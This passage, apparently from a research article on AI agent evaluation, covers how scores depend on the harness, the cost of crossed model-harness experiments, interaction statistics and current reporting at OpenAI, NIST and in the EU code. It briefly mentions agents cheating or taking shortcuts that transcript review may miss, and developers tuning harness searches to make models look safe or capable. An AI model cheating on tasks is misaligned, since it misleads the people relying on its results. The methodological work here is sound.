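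Risk assessments need the model's score in the best of several harnesses, which the evaluator finds by adjusting the prompts, tools and critics. NAAIMES advises recording what changed at each step of this search, why, and what effect it had. It also warns that the search can underestimate a model, or overestimate it if the changes fit the test too closely. To avoid overestimating, evaluators can choose the best harness on one set of tasks and report the model's score on another.

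The card should also include how much effort went into this search. A developer might give up early to make its model look safe, or try dozens of harnesses and publish only the best result to make it look capable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent such choices. Reporting the number of harnesses tried, the money spent and the score after each change would make them easier to detect. If the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped, the model can probably do better than its final score.

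### The smallest useful experiment

Running two models in two harnesses, and repeating each run, is the smallest experiment that can estimate the interaction between model and harness and compare it with rerun noise. A design this small addresses critics' objection that crossed designs cost too much. It would cost much less than the roughly $100,000 that Li and colleagues spent on model use for their whole study, which covered seven models and several other experiments.

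They also published the average cost of one attempt at an AutoLab task in Claude Code. Two harnesses, 36 tasks and three runs require 216 attempts per model, so the total depends mostly on which models are compared:

| Models | Cost per attempt | Cost of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0 | $4.30 and $3.90 | about $1,800 |
| GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 | $16.50 and $33.00 | about $10,700 |
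| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | $89.90 and $16.50 | about $23,000 |

These figures are based on the second harness costing the same as Claude Code, but its cost could be very different. On AutoLab, Kimi K2.6 cost five times as much in one harness as in another. The figures also leave out discounts for cached input, so the real bill could be lower.

A team that has already compared models in one harness has half of the results it needs. Testing GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in a second harness would cost about $5,300. The team could limit this test to models whose ranking matters and whose scores are close, since changing the harness is unlikely to reverse a very large lead.

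Coding experiments are far cheaper. Zhang and colleagues list a total cost of $216 for all nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. The four that pair GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 with the minimal and full harnesses cost $91.

The smallest design can detect only fairly large interactions. GPT-5.5's results on the AutoLab tasks imply a standard error of almost 0.02 for the difference between two harnesses. The interaction is the difference between two such differences, one for each model. If the other model's results are equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is √2 times as large, or nearly 0.03. The experiment would then detect an interaction of 0.08 about four times in five.

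That is enough to find a serious mismatch. Between pi-mono and the modified mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.6 gained 0.43 and GPT-5.4 lost 0.13, an interaction of 0.56. Comparing finished products takes more evidence because the interaction can be much smaller. Moving from Claude Code to OpenCode raised the score by 0.046 for Kimi K2.7-Code and 0.014 for GPT-5.5, an interaction of 0.032. With two harnesses, the experiment also can't show how much scores would vary across harnesses in general.

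For larger comparisons, Hardy and colleagues project from their statistical model that planning the tests around the main sources of uncertainty could cut the cost of ranking models by up to 83%. This figure applies to rankings across many kinds of task.

Zhang and colleagues would publish four statistics from a crossed experiment: the variances HV and MV, the ratio between their averages, the number of times two models swap places, and a measure of the interaction called partial eta squared:

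partial η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error).

Here SS is a sum of squares, and the error term comes from the reruns. Partial eta squared is easy to misread because it leaves out the main effects. Calculated from the two runs of each pair in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, it is 0.92, but the interaction explained at most 9% of the variation in scores. The 0.92 shows only that the interaction was large compared with rerun noise.

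It also depends on what counts as an observation. The figure of 0.92 comes from counting each run's overall percentage as one observation. Counting each attempt at a task instead would add the differences between easy and hard tasks to the error, and the value would fall below 0.001. The ratio of HV to MV is also unstable. It was 8.72 in the first run of the grid and 6.76 in the second, although no pair's score changed by more than one point.

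The most useful thing to publish is the score of every run for every model-harness pair, preferably task by task. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic suits their question and see the size of each effect in points, which is easier to use than a ratio when choosing a model.

### Current practice

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closest to a public crossed design. It names the harness beside each result and lists different reasoning settings separately. The data that Hardy and colleagues analysed cover 287 of the 438 possible model-harness pairs across its nine benchmarks, about two-thirds, counting only the models and harnesses that appear on each benchmark. Coverage ranges from 14 of 26 pairs on USACO to 23 of 26 on Online-Mind2Web. The same pair rarely attempts the same task more than once, so the leaderboard is better for identifying the harness's effect than for measuring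 noise.

Companies also publish results from their own research, where the harness can be harder to identify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on tasks from the company's researchers generally rose between January and July. The report mentions Codex but gives no harness version, prompts, limits or stopping rule, and it notes that the researchers' tools are changing rapidly. The mix of tasks also changed, so the rise could come from better models, better harnesses or a different choice of tasks.

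This matters little for the report's main purpose of measuring how much agents contribute to research at OpenAI, where researchers use the model and harness together. It matters more to anyone who treats the trend as evidence about models alone. OpenAI says it will continue to publish such results while protecting security and proprietary information. Including the harness version and a list of major changes since January would make the trend easier to interpret and reveal little sensitive information.

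The report is more informative about human help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The report also states that an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and that the results exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to check, excluding those tasks inflates their success rate.

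In November, OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its headline result, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved complex code for running trained models. With a gap that wide, changing the mix of tasks could substantially change the overall figure even if the model and harness stayed the same, so the card for such a result also needs to describe the tasks.

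Government guidance is still at an early stage. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on testing language models and agents. It describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NAAIMES's July document excludes agent evaluations from its scope, so it refers readers to the NIST draft for advice on harness design. The NAAIMES advice on prompts and on recording changes still applies to many agent evaluations.

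The same US center, at NIST, has also published advice on reading agents' transcripts. It warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating, suggests searching the logs with AI tools, and encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results. That description would be worth adding to the card's observability layer, because a reader who sees only a score can't tell whether anyone looked for shortcuts like those Li and colleagues found.

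The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For an agent, reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without a record of the harness version, prompts and limits. But a company could keep this record for regulators without publishing it, so leaderboard readers might still see only a model's name and score.
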